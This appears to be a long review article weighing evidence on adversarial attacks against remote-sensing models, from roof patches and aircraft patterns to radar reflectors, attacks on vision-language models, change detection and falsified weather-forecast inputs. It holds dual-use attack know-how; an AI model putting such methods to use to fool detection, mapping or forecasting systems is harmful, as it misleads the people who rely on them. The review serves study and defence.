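A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. In an image with 30 cm pixels, it is 15 pixels long and 6 wide, or 90 pixels in all. The table gives the same calculation for other pixel sizes and for a one-square-metre sheet on the roof.

| Pixel width | Where such images occur | Pixels in the car | Pixels in the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cm | Simulated drone images used by Shrestha and colleagues | about 2,580 | about 320 |
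| 15 cm | Aerial photographs used to train car detectors | 360 | 44 |
| 30 cm | Detailed satellite images | 90 | 11 |
| 10 m | Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, the whole patch covers only about three by four pixels. Each pixel records roughly the average colour of its square of ground, so the image doesn't show any finer detail. A larger patch helps, but it can't be bigger than the roof it sits on.

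At 10-metre resolution, the car covers 8% of one pixel. Changing the entire sheet from black to white would alter that pixel by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 steps on the 8-bit scale. That is close to the 2/255 budget used in digital tests, but those tests can alter every pixel in the image, while the sheet can alter only one. No detector could pick out a single car at this resolution anyway, so there is no need to hide it.

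Du and colleagues conclude that physical attacks are a "palpable threat" to models that process satellite imagery, but their images were taken from 40 and 60 metres. Cars seen from orbit span far fewer pixels, so there is little reason to expect the same result. Aircraft are a better target, since an airliner 40 metres long spans about 133 pixels at 30 cm per pixel. Even larger painted surfaces might work at coarser resolutions, as in a study of a satellite's cloud detector, but that attack also has to account for infrared bands.

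Researchers have tested patterns for hiding aircraft mainly on screen and on model aircraft. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) compared ten detectors digitally. For the physical tests, they pasted photographs of printed patches into aerial images and photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances. They reported these physical results mostly as examples, so it is hard to tell how often the patches failed.

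The 2023 study by Lian, Wang and colleagues was more systematic, testing 20 detectors on 1:400 scale model aircraft. It surrounded each aircraft with a printed pattern instead of placing a patch on top. Without the patterns, the detectors' average confidence ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. When the attacker knew the detector model, ten detectors missed all 18 aircraft. A pattern made for the small detector YOLOv5n also hid every aircraft from seven others, but one made for the older YOLOv2 worked poorly against other detectors.

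At 1:400 scale, a 10 cm model represents a 40-metre aircraft, and a printed square 10 cm wide represents 1,600 square metres of patterned ground. A camera one metre away represents a camera at 400 metres, but with almost no air in between to blur the picture. These tests show that a pattern can survive printing and photography, but not that anyone could cover part of an airfield with it, keep it flat and clean, and escape the notice of a person looking at the same image.

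The tests with physical models provide a second example of an attack that worked on screen but weakened off it. In the 2022 digital tests, patches placed beside aircraft reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 21%, where 100% meant that it found everything it had found in the unaltered images. In the 2023 tests with models, the same type of patch lowered its average confidence from 0.86 to 0.77. The two measures are not equivalent, but most of the effect had gone. Patches placed beside cars also worked poorly off screen.

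### Would an ordinary cover work as well?

People hid vehicles from aircraft long before neural networks existed. Hartnett and colleagues argue that adversarial patches are worth taking seriously only if they work at least about as well as low-tech methods such as camouflage and decoys. They did not make this comparison, and note that there was little to compare once their patches had failed.

Several of the other studies also tested random patterns of the same size as the designed ones, which gives a partial answer. A random pattern covers the same part of the car without exploiting anything about the model, much as a plain sheet would. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, mAP was 56.2% for uncovered cars, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with a designed patch. The random pattern alone accounted for 72% of the loss, so comparing only uncovered cars with those carrying the designed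 patch would greatly overstate the effect of the design.

Du and colleagues also tested random patterns, but only on screen. Outdoors, they compared patched cars only with bare ones. The lack of an outdoor test of random patterns matters most in the car park, where a random pattern on screen cut confidence by 51% on average. The real patches cut it by 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, so any large sheet on the roof might have done as much. Only the blue car, with a reduction of 79%, clearly exceeded the random pattern. The side street is better evidence for the design itself, because roof patches there cut confidence by 66% to 80%, compared with 29% for random ones on screen. A printed random pattern might behave differently from one on screen, which the team could have checked by filming one.

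For aircraft, the design of the patch mattered more in the 2022 benchmark. YOLOv2 kept 94% of its average precision with random noise patches on the aircraft, but only 6% with designed ones. The Swin Transformer, the most resistant of the ten detectors, kept 89% with random patches and 74% with designed ones. The random patches may have had so little effect because they covered a smaller share of each target than a sheet on a car roof does.

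Shrestha and colleagues compared every attack with a control of the same size, and their results for detectors are the least favourable to patches. Most of the failures came from having any object on the vehicle. After they subtracted that effect, their two main designs raised the failure rate of any detector by no more than 2.6 percentage points. Segmentation models were sometimes more vulnerable, and the net effect on one of them was 12 points.

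A tarpaulin or camouflage net has advantages over even a random pattern. It can cover the whole vehicle and deceive a human analyst as well as software. It also doesn't depend on a particular model, so it won't stop working when the operator installs an update. Du and colleagues present their ground patches as convenient because the driver can park inside the pattern without altering the car, but a carport offers the same convenience.

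A patch would have an advantage if the vehicle had to stay uncovered and ready to drive, and if only software had to be fooled. Even then, the attacker would need to know a lot about the detector and the camera, and couldn't easily check from the ground whether the patch was working. The case for using patches as decoys is weaker still, at least on RAND's evidence. RAND's patches produced false objects on screen and in close-up photographs but none in the drone footage, and Hartnett and colleagues note that a printed picture of some other object might also fool a model. None of these studies compared how often a detector missed the same vehicle with a designed patch, a random pattern and a tarpaulin.

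## Are infrared bands and radar harder to fool than colour images?

Extra bands make it harder to fool a model with a pattern laid on the ground, because the materials must look right in every band at once. But an attacker who edits the image file can change an infrared value as easily as a red one. Edits to radar images mislead recognition models at least as easily as edits to photographs do, but nobody appears to have published a demonstration of such an attack using a real radar and real objects on the ground.

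### What is imperceptible in a band nobody looks at?

A change to a photograph is imperceptible if a person comparing the two versions would not notice it. That test makes little sense for infrared bands. An analyst can display them in false colour, for example with near-infrared shown as red, but whether a small change is visible then depends on how the software scales the sensor's values to the range of the screen.

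The sensor's noise, the random variation between repeated readings of the same surface, is a better standard for judging the size of a change. Nobody can find a change much smaller than the noise by inspecting a single pixel. On a 12-bit sensor, a budget of 2/255 is about 32 levels. If the signal is 150 times as strong as the noise, a surface that reads 1,500 has noise of about 10 levels, so the budget allows a change about three times as large as the noise. If the ratio is only 50, the noise is about 30 levels, and the same change is hard to tell from it. The design requirements for Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites span this range, from a ratio of 50 in one shortwave-infrared band to 174 in a near-infrared one, each set at a reference brightness for that band.

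A perturbation of the same size can therefore stand out in one band and disappear in another. Converting the data to 8 bits makes tampering harder to find, because each 8-bit step covers 16 of the original levels. Noise of 10 levels is largely lost in the rounding, but an attack of two steps, or 32 levels, remains. Anyone who wants to check images for tampering has a reason to keep the original values.

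### A cloud filter with three bands and with thirteen

The best evidence that extra bands can help comes from a study of cloud detection. PhiSat-1, a small European Space Agency satellite, used an onboard neural network to label each image cloudy or clear, and sent only the clear ones to the ground. If someone could make clear ground look cloudy to the network, the satellite would discard its images of that place.

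*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility. Five of the researchers had also worked on the trial with patterned cars. The team rebuilt the network from its published description and trained it on images from Sentinel-2, which records 13 bands. Like the original, their detector used only three of these, two blue and one near-infrared. It labelled 95% of ordinary test images correctly.

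The team then used white-box access to the network to design a square pattern meant to make the detector report clouds. To keep the pattern realistic, they measured the reflectance of ordinary exterior paints and allowed only values that mixtures of those paints could produce. They inserted the pattern digitally into 400 test images that the detector had already correctly labelled as clear, so its accuracy without the pattern was necessarily 100%.

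| Detector | Limits on the pattern | Clear scenes labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bands | No pattern present | 100 |
| 3 bands | No limits | 3 |
| 3 bands | Possible with mixtures of the paints | 12 |
| 3 bands | Also close to existing paints | 19 |
| 3 bands | Also camouflaged against hills | 28 |
| 3 bands | Also camouflaged against desert, not hills | 37 |
| 3 bands, wider network | Close to existing paints | 38 |
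| 3 bands, deeper network | Close to existing paints | 25 |
| 13 bands | Close to existing paints | 96 |

Enlarging the network without adding bands helped only a little, but using all 13 bands almost removed the effect. The team designed a new pattern for each detector, so the attack's failure was not due to using a pattern made for a different model. Du and colleagues suggest that it is hard to mislead all 13 channels at once with one pattern. A more specific reason is that one of Sentinel-2's bands lies at a wavelength where water vapour absorbs nearly all the sunlight before it can return from the ground. In that band, high clouds look bright and the ground looks black, whatever its colour.

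The camouflaged patterns resembled the surrounding land in visible light but still misled the three-band detector most of the time, so an analyst checking the colour image might have seen nothing wrong. Camouflage weakened the attack, though, as did each of the other limits.

Du and colleagues did not physically make the pattern. It measured 100 by 100 pixels, which at 20 metres per pixel would cover 4 square kilometres. They point out that solar farms and airports can be larger. But the pattern would consist of 10,000 squares, each about the size of a basketball court and each with its own colour. When the team split the pattern into four smaller square patches with the same total area, accuracy recovered to 87% if the patches were far apart and 62% if they were close together. If the attack depends on the number of pixels, a pattern for a satellite with 5-metre pixels would need to cover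 only a quarter of a square kilometre.

The main tests also lack the control that proved important for car roofs, a plain white surface of the same size. Such a surface might itself look like cloud to a three-band detector, so it is unclear how much the design added. The 13-band result comes from one network and from patterns restricted to paint. An attacker who edited the image file would not face that restriction, but the team reports no test of such an attack on the 13-band detector. No replication or outdoor test appears to have followed, so the 96% figure remains a single promising result.

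### Do hundreds of bands resist edits to the file?

If paint is what limits attacks on extra bands, those bands should help a digital attacker, who alters the data directly. For the simple model that adds up every value, going from three bands to 200 would raise the advantage of an aligned change over random noise from about 443 times to about 3,620 times. In their 2022 review, Xu and colleagues judged the threat to be more serious for hyperspectral classifiers than for ordinary optical ones, because the input has so many dimensions and training data are scarce.

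In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attacked six networks on four standard hyperspectral data sets. They describe the network designs as robust, and each network classified between 92% and 99.9% of the unaltered data correctly. The table shows the networks' accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, after training with no special precautions.

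| Network | Pavia (%) | Salinas (%) | Houston (%) | Washington (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DilatedFCN | 51.4 | 44.9 | 42.1 | 63.5 |
| SSFCN | 13.5 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 73.5 |
| SpaFCN | 50.1 | 58.2 | 14.4 | 74.0 |
| SACNet | 65.0 | 63.5 | 76.8 | 85.1 |
| RCCA | 67.3 | 46.8 | 59.7 | 26.3 |
| S³ANet | 78.7 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

Each column compares networks on the same scene, and on Salinas their accuracy ranged from 9.5% to 76.3%. RCCA came second on Pavia and last on Washington. The network's design and the scene both make a large difference, so the number of bands alone doesn't determine how easily a network is fooled.

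Most of these scores are far above those of the 23 colour-image classifiers that Mei and colleagues attacked, which all fell below 0.05%. This difference does not show that hyperspectral images are safer, because the attacks differed and Zhang and colleagues chose networks that already had a reputation for robustness.

Neighbouring hyperspectral bands record nearly the same thing, so if an attack changes the bands unevenly, averaging each band with its neighbours should remove much of the change. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) tested an attack against this kind of smoothing and against added random noise, and reports that the attack remained effective on three data sets. The similarity between bands may even help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues argue that a disturbance can spread through closely related bands and distort the whole spectrum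 that a model uses to recognise a material.

When they trained networks on attacked images, which normally makes a model more robust, the remaining errors were concentrated in a single class. This pattern did not appear in two optical satellite collections. In one scene, the networks labelled a lot of bare soil as meadow. A map with such errors would be wrong in a consistent direction and could mislead someone measuring how much land had lost its vegetation.

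### Does the model use the infrared band?

An extra band can expose a false pattern only if the model uses that band. In *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023) measured how much models rely on near-infrared compared with visible light. They compared two ways of combining the bands. In early fusion, the network receives red, green, blue and near-infrared together as a four-band image. In late fusion, one network processes the colour image and another the near-infrared, and the model merges their results just before making a prediction.

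To measure reliance on a band, the team replaced it in each image with the same band from another image chosen at random. They then calculated

(accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before.

For example, a model whose accuracy fell from 92% to 46% when it received the wrong near-infrared data would score 0.5. A score near zero would mean that the model hardly used the band.

The first task was to classify aircraft in satellite images by role, such as fighter or large transport. Early-fusion models relied more on visible light, and late-fusion models more on near-infrared. Godfrey and colleagues' explanation is that visible light supplies three of the four inputs in early fusion, while in late fusion the visible and near-infrared branches each supply half of the features the model uses to choose its answer.

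Their second experiment contradicts that explanation. For models that labelled every pixel as ground, foliage, building and so on, both designs relied more on visible light, late fusion even more so than early fusion. The team trained only one such model of each design because of the cost, so chance may have played a part. Still, a developer can't tell from the architecture alone which bands a model will use.

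A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which bands it relies on. The aircraft classifiers all scored between 91.8% and 92.5%, including one given only colour images and one given only near-infrared. When either source is enough to solve the task, training does little to teach a model to check one against the other.

Godfrey and colleagues then degraded the images with 15 kinds of disturbance, including noise, blur and simulated weather. When they disturbed every band, the aircraft classifiers all lost a similar amount of accuracy, so the fourth band gave no general protection. For the two fusion models that labelled pixels, disturbing only the visible bands did almost as much damage as disturbing all the bands.

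These disturbances were natural, not attacks, but the second result suggests that someone who can alter only visible colours, such as with a printed sheet, might fool a model without changing the infrared bands. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models* (2023) tested similar models, including the effects of poisoned training data. Du and colleagues' 13-band detector may be resistant because the extra bands carry information relevant to its task that the first three lack.

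### Thermal images and language models

Near-infrared cameras record mostly reflected sunlight, while thermal cameras record heat that objects emit. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a disturbance that looks like warm, turbulent air could mislead vision-language models. They computed a single pattern using one version of the image-text model CLIP and added it to every test image. Five versions of CLIP, including that one, then classified each image by scene.

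The pattern changed the chosen category for 48.5% of images on average, or 47% excluding the known model. Su and colleagues compared it with four disturbances not optimised against any model: turbulence, stripes, hot and cold blocks, and sensor drift. These changed the category for between 28% and 37% of images.

The perturbation budget was 100/255, or 39% of the full range, which is fifty times the usual 2/255. If the 8-bit scale covered 200 to 400 kelvin, as in the earlier example, a change of that size would be about 78 kelvin. Thermal images often cover a much narrower range, but even over 20 kelvin the change would be almost 8 kelvin. Su and colleagues describe the pattern as nearly invisible at 20/255, but its success rate at that strength was only 12.9% in a smaller test.

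They then showed the altered images to six models that answer questions in words. The table gives the percentage of scenes each model identified correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | Designed pattern | Four other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2 | 21.8 | 20.9–22.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.7 | 14.6 | 16.6–19.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 14.4–17.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 16.7–19.2 |
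| GeoChat | 24.3 | 19.4 | 19.8–21.1 |
| H2RSVLM | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.8–22.2 |

The designed pattern was the most damaging for only three of the six models, and its margin was never more than about two percentage points. Most of the harm came from disturbing the image with any pattern, as with sheets on car roofs. Even before any interference, the best model identified barely a third of the scenes.

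Qwen2.5-VL's score for naming infrared cues rose from 86.6% to 94.4% on the altered images. Su and colleagues say that the model mistook the pattern for real thermal evidence such as convection. The other four disturbances also raised the score to about 94%. The model may well invent thermal explanations for odd textures, but an attacker would not need a specially designed pattern to cause that.

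It is also uncertain how many of the test images were thermal. The team drew on five public collections and removed images whose file names or metadata indicated colour. Several of those collections consist largely of ordinary colour pictures from online maps, so any that weren't marked as colour could have stayed in the test.

These results are difficult to compare with those for colour images. In *GeoThreat*, an attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255 made vision-language models describe a chosen false scene at least half the time. But that attack computed a new change for every image, while Su and colleagues used one pattern for all of them, which makes it much harder to mislead a model. The gap between the two results is therefore weak evidence about whether thermal images are harder to falsify than colour images.

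### Why a printed pattern means little to a radar

A synthetic-aperture radar sends out pulses as it moves and calculates an image from their echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Software then lines up the peaks and troughs of the echoes received at many points along the flight path and combines them to work out where each reflection came from and how strong it was.

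How bright an object appears in a radar image depends on its shape, material and surface roughness, and on the direction from which the radar views it. Ink changes almost none of these, so a printed pattern that fools a camera would barely show up in a radar image. A metal object with the right shape can produce a bright spot when viewed from one direction and almost nothing from another.

Someone who edits a radar image can raise or lower every pixel separately. Someone who places metal reflectors in the scene has far less control. To a good approximation,

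image of scene with reflectors = image of scene + image of reflectors.

The attacker can choose only where a few objects stand and which way they face. Each object adds a bright spot and any side effects of the processing, but the attacker cannot use it to darken a chosen pixel.

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) lists further difficulties. The attacker may not know the radar's resolution or imaging mode, and the effect has to survive changes in viewpoint and later processing. The paper used a model of how objects scatter radar waves to make its altered images more realistic. But a later critique points out that the method allowed artificial reflections in radar shadow, the area behind an object, where a real reflector would send nothing back because the pulses do not reach it.

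Edits to the image file avoid all these obstacles. Xu and colleagues describe experiments in which altered radar images that fooled one model were more likely than altered optical images to fool others. The wrong answers fell mostly into a few classes. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) says that earlier attacks on radar recognition often needed visible distortions. Its method slightly warps the image instead, and the paper reports better transfer between models with less noticeable changes. The value of making changes less noticeable is debatable, because few people can judge by eye whether a radar image looks right.

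### Has anyone fooled radar recognition outside a simulation?

Lemeire, Law and colleagues wrote in *SAIPAS* in November 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on radar target recognition. They repeated this in an October 2026 revision, and no published test appears to contradict it. Papers on the subject often call attacks "physical" when they exist only in a computer. *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a 2024 Chinese review of the field, calls these attacks "pseudo-physical".

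In one of the more careful simulations, Lemeire and colleagues searched for an arrangement of reflectors on and around a vehicle that would mislead a classifier from any viewing direction. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. The team calculated each reflector's echo from the physics of reflection, passed it through a simulated radar, and added the result to real images from MSTAR, a US military data set from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle.

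When the attacker knew the classifier, the arrangement caused errors in 69.1% of the images that the model had previously identified correctly. Randomly placed reflectors that still covered every direction caused errors in only 7.4%, so most of the effect came from the design, unlike in the digital tests of car-roof patterns. Doubling the number of reflectors in the designed arrangement raised its rate to 82.2%. An attacker who knew the exact viewing direction reached rates of up to 99.2%, but the team measured these on the same images it had used to design the arrangement.

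Some arrangements also worked on models they were not designed for. One designed against AConvNet, a network built for radar images, fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time. MobileNetV2 was harder to fool than the other models. The attacker in these tests still knew the radar's technical specifications.

Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation ignores waves that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and that it does not account for the vehicle blocking a reflector from view. Reflectors placed at the calculated positions could obstruct moving parts, and they have to be realigned if the vehicle drives off. Imperfect surfaces and small departures from the planned flight path could weaken the effect further.

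The data set may have made the attack look easier or harder than it would be elsewhere. All the images of a given type of vehicle show the same physical scene from different angles, so a classifier can learn to recognise the ground as well as the vehicle. It could not rely on that ground in a new location, and nobody knows how the reflectors would perform against a model trained on more varied scenes.

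### Interference in real radar images

Radio interference has already affected real radar images. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites sometimes record bright stripes where equipment on the ground transmits at the same frequencies as their radar, and open-source investigators have used these stripes to locate military radars. The damage to the image is usually a side effect of transmissions made for another purpose.

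The stripes prove that a signal from the ground can alter a satellite's radar image without access to the file, but not that someone could choose the label a model gives to a vehicle. A stripe covers part of the scene with meaningless brightness, which an analyst can often recognise as a fault. Deliberate jamming would likewise deny people a usable image, which makes it an attack on availability.

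Engineers have also built and tested devices that create false targets in radar images. This spoofing could deceive a person as well as a model, because the forged echo is in the data. The Chinese review suggests, as a direction for research, that future attacks might transmit signals finely adjusted specifically to mislead a recognition model. On present evidence, an operator who relies on radar has more reason to prepare for lost images and false echoes than for reflectors arranged to exploit a neural network.

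## Does using observations over time make a system harder to mislead?

Repeated observations should make a system harder to mislead if it judges each image separately and then compares the answers, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. When a model combines images from several dates into one answer, a small edit to one image can also spoil the output for the others. The clearest evidence of this comes from digital attacks on models that compare two satellite images. Errors spread in a similar way in attacks on AI weather forecasts, but those attacks assume that the attacker can edit the forecast's starting data directly.

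There are good reasons to expect either outcome. A satellite returns to the same place under different light, in different weather and at a slightly different angle, so an attacker has to fool the model again on every pass. If ten images show a forest and one shows a car park, software can discard the odd one out. But a model that learns from how images taken on different dates relate to each other must use each image to interpret the others, so a false image has as much influence as a genuine one.

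### One patch, several passes

The earliest known attack on satellite-image classifiers used repeated views of the same places. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) chose 66 places from a public collection of satellite images, each with at least eight usable views. They kept only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with little cloud and a high sun. With white-box access to the classifier, they designed a coloured square for each place to make the classifier give a chosen false label, such as "hospital" or "crop field". They inserted the square digitally into every view at the right scale.

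| Width of the square | Images used to design it | Chosen false label (%) | Any wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5 | 43.2 |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3 | 51.7 |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5 | 61.5 |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1 | 67.3 |

A square designed from a single image rarely produced the chosen label. In one example, a square on a helipad made the classifier label the scene an office building on the first date, but the classifier correctly labelled an almost identical image from the next date as a helipad. The views were not perfectly aligned, so the square also appeared in a slightly different place each time. The squares succeeded less often in large scenes such as stadiums and shopping malls, where they covered fewer pixels.

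Designing the square from four images instead of one worked much better, but this does not prove that it would keep working on later passes. The published rates combine the images used in the design with the rest. With eight views, a square that worked only on its design images would score 12.5% if designed from one image and 50% if designed from four, and the measured rates were close to these. The team also did not test a plain square of the same size, which would have covered the centre of the scene too.

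The classifier judged every image separately, so the study cannot show how well a system that compared dates would do. Suppose a system accepts a label only if at least five of eight views agree. If each view failed independently 19.2% of the time, the attacker would win the vote less than 1% of the time. If each view failed 53.1% of the time, the attacker would win 43% of the time. But failures on different dates are unlikely to be independent, because the same square lies in the same place. If the classifier always failed at some places and never at others, voting would make no difference.

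### When one altered date spoils both

Semantic change detection compares images from two dates to find where the land has changed and label what was there before and after. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, August 2026) reports attacks on six such models, using four collections of image pairs. The attacks were white-box and could change each value in each image by up to 2/255.

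Their main score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model finds the change and gives the right land cover. The table shows this score, averaged over the four collections, before and after an attack on both images. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the team altered only one image, and show how much of its score each model lost for the date of the unaltered image.

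| Model | Main score, before → after | Later date's loss when only the earlier image was altered (%) | Earlier date's loss when only the later image was altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 61.5 → 10.8 | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| EGMSNet | 74.3 → 8.4 | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| BGSNet | 70.6 → 8.0 | 52.2 | 49.0 |
| CPGNet | 75.2 → 8.2 | 45.8 | 41.0 |
| ChangeMamba | 76.0 → 8.3 | 31.9 | 27.4 |
| FoBa | 73.5 → 11.3 | 59.2 | 57.8 |

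Random noise reduced the main score by at most 0.05%, and shifting the images by up to one pixel reduced it by 1.4% to 3.2%. The noise was typically weaker than the attack, which makes it an imperfect control, but the difference between their effects is so large that this probably matters little.

When the main score collapsed, the models' score for locating change alone fell by only 23% to 32%. But that attack targeted the final labels. When Yu and colleagues targeted the map of changed pixels instead, the score for locating change fell by 70% to 86%, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that locating change is inherently more robust. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could wrongly conclude that a vulnerable part of the model was safe.

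Damage spreads between dates partly because of how these models produce their output. A model labels the land cover on each date, uses both images to make a single map of changed pixels, and keeps the labels only where that map shows a change. An edit to a June image can therefore alter the shared map and add or remove pixels in the September output. The networks also mix information from the two images at earlier stages, in different ways. FoBa lost more than half of its score for the untouched date, while EGMSNet lost between a quarter and a third. The study did not isolate the cause, so it is unclear which design choice would keep the damage from spreading.

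Comparing each new image with a trusted one from an archive limited the damage in these tests but did not keep the output usable. When the team altered only the later image, the models' overall scores fell by 53% to 70%, compared with 85% to 90% when it altered both.

### Hidden changes, false changes and wrong transitions

Suppose a model compares images of two plots of land from June and September. Loggers cleared the northern plot in July, so the correct entry for it is "forest to bare soil". The southern plot was meadow on both dates. An attack could cause three kinds of error:

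- A hidden change: the map shows no change in the northern plot, and the clearing goes unnoticed.
- A false change: the map shows that the southern plot went from meadow to building, and an inspector drives out to an ordinary field.
- A wrong transition: the map marks the northern plot as changed but records "bare soil to forest", so the clearing counts as regrowth.

A wrong transition may be the hardest of these errors to notice. The outline on the map still matches a real change on the ground, so a person who checks only whether something changed there will find that it did. Wrong transitions were also very common in the tests. The table gives the range across the six models, in percent.

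| Collection | Type of land and pixel width | Hidden changes | False changes | Wrong transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiUCD-Mini | Urban, 0.1 m | 2–19 | 5–18 | 99–100 |
| JL1 | Cropland, 0.75 m | 2–44 | 18–67 | 97–100 |
| LandsatSCD | Dryland, 30 m | 16–35 | 4–24 | 70–91 |
| SECOND | Urban, 0.5–3 m | 3–32 | 24–47 | 95–99 |

The columns are not directly comparable. Hidden changes are a share of the real changes that the model found before the attack. False changes are a share of all unchanged pixels, and wrong transitions are a share of the real changes that the model still marked. Most of a scene usually stays the same, so even a modest rate of false changes can produce many of them. In a scene of 10,000 pixels where 1,000 have changed, a rate of 20% would mean 1,800 false changes. The rates for false changes and wrong transitions also include mistakes that the models make on unaltered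 images.

Yu and colleagues did not try to choose which error occurred, so they did not test the harder task of hiding one illegal clearing without changing the rest of the map.

The attack also worked poorly on models it was not designed for, lowering the main score by only 4.4% on average, compared with 88% on the model used to design it. The largest fall on a different model was 26.6%, between CPGNet and BGSNet, which share the same type of image encoder. In Xu and Ghamisi's 2022 tests, a single attack misled 15 unknown classifiers most of the time, but that attack was designed to transfer between models. Because this one was not, Yu and colleagues warn against treating its poor transfer as evidence of security.

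All four collections contain only red, green and blue bands, including the one from Landsat, whose instruments also record other bands. The study therefore cannot show whether infrared would have helped. It was also entirely digital. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Hao, Dang and Li designed patches to mislead models that detect changes to buildings. The patches altered only the later image, as they would if someone laid a pattern on the ground after the first satellite pass.

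### Whole seasons of images

Models that map crops often use images from a whole season, because two crops may look alike on one day but turn green and ripen at different times. There appears to be no published attack on these models, or on models that map land cover from many dates. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' tests on pairs of images, which are the shortest possible time series. In those tests, the main score fell by 80% to 99% on cropland and by 56% to 88% on dryland.

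A pixel with 10 bands on 30 dates supplies 300 numbers. If a simple model adds them all up, an attacker who alters one date can shift the total only a thirtieth as much as one who alters every date. A long series should therefore protect against someone who controls a single image, but not against an intruder in the archive, who could make small changes to every date that all push the total in the same direction, and would have more numbers to change than in a short series.

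In practice, models do not give every date equal weight. If a model tells wheat from maize using images from a few weeks in spring, an attacker needs to alter only those images. However, crop models also have to handle dates lost to cloud. A model that handles missing images well might also depend less on a false one, but neither this nor the attack on key dates has been tested.

### A false start for a weather forecast

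AI weather models link dates even more tightly because they use each forecast as the starting point for the next, so an error in the starting data can affect every later forecast. GenCast, a model from Google, takes two global grids of atmospheric values such as temperature, wind and pressure, one for the present and one for 12 hours earlier. It starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a forecast for 12 hours ahead, then uses that forecast as input for the next one. It repeats the process with different noise to produce a range of possible outcomes.

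Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, made small changes to both starting grids so that a later forecast would show a chosen event in a chosen region. They produced false forecasts of hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain, and could also hide real events. In one test with data from 2005, they moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina so that the storm appeared to miss New Orleans.

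The paper's best-known claim is that the attack changes "less than 0.1 %" of the measurements, comparable to tampering with data from one weather satellite. This percentage describes the strength of the changes, not the share of values an attacker would have to change. The attack's rules don't limit how many values may change, so the values at every point on Earth may change slightly. The rules require the changes to each variable to average zero across the grid and to have a standard deviation below a set limit. In a preprint from April 2025, Imgrund and colleagues express this limit as a level of noise relative to the error that forecasters already expect in the grid.

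A later experiment gives a better idea of the size of these changes. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack with a limit taken from the original software, 0.07 in standardised units. Surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 21 kelvin across the globe, so this limit would allow typical temperature changes of about 1.5 kelvin.

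### From a satellite to the grid

The attack relies on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the attacker knows the model completely, which is more plausible here than in most fields because developers have published many of the leading weather models, including GenCast. The second is that the attacker can choose the changes to the grid itself. In practice, weather services calculate the grid from observations by satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, in a process called data assimilation.

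Assimilation combines new observations with a short forecast from earlier data, weighting each by its reliability. In a very simplified case, the forecast gives 10 °C and a satellite reports 12 °C. If the two are equally reliable, the result is 11 °C. If nine other equally reliable instruments report 10 °C, the result falls to 10.18 °C, which removes most of the error from a false satellite reading. Real systems also let each observation affect neighbouring points and other variables. Someone who controlled one satellite would have to work backwards through all of this to produce a particular pattern in the grid.

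Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack raw observations. Instead, they kept the changes small to represent the limited influence of one satellite. They had good reason to choose a polar-orbiting satellite, because it passes over nearly every point on Earth about twice a day and satellites supply around 90% of the data that weather services assimilate. But no one has shown that false readings from one satellite would produce the required changes after assimilation.

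Timing is another obstacle, because the attacker has to choose the changes before the true state of the atmosphere is known and so has to rely on a forecast of it. They would also need lasting access to the satellite, its data link or the ground station that handles its data, and might have to keep falsifying readings to sustain a false forecast.

### Would anyone notice?

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect the altered data under theoretically ideal conditions. The highest detection rate was 3.07%, which supports their claim that the changes are small enough to pass for ordinary noise. They conclude that detection is unlikely to work in practice and argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models until they can fully trust their data sources.

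Other researchers have since found signs of the attack that a different kind of check might detect. Ueyama and colleagues were studying whether people could one day reduce extreme rain by changing the real atmosphere, and they compared their own method with the attack. They ran the attack on all 219 events worldwide in 2022 that met their threshold for extreme rainfall, altering only temperature and wind. It cut the forecast rain in the target areas by 95% on average. In some cases the rain vanished, whereas a real disturbance would be expected to push some of it into neighbouring areas. The changes to temperature and wind were largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. They also moved GenCast's internal calculations away from those that real weather produces.

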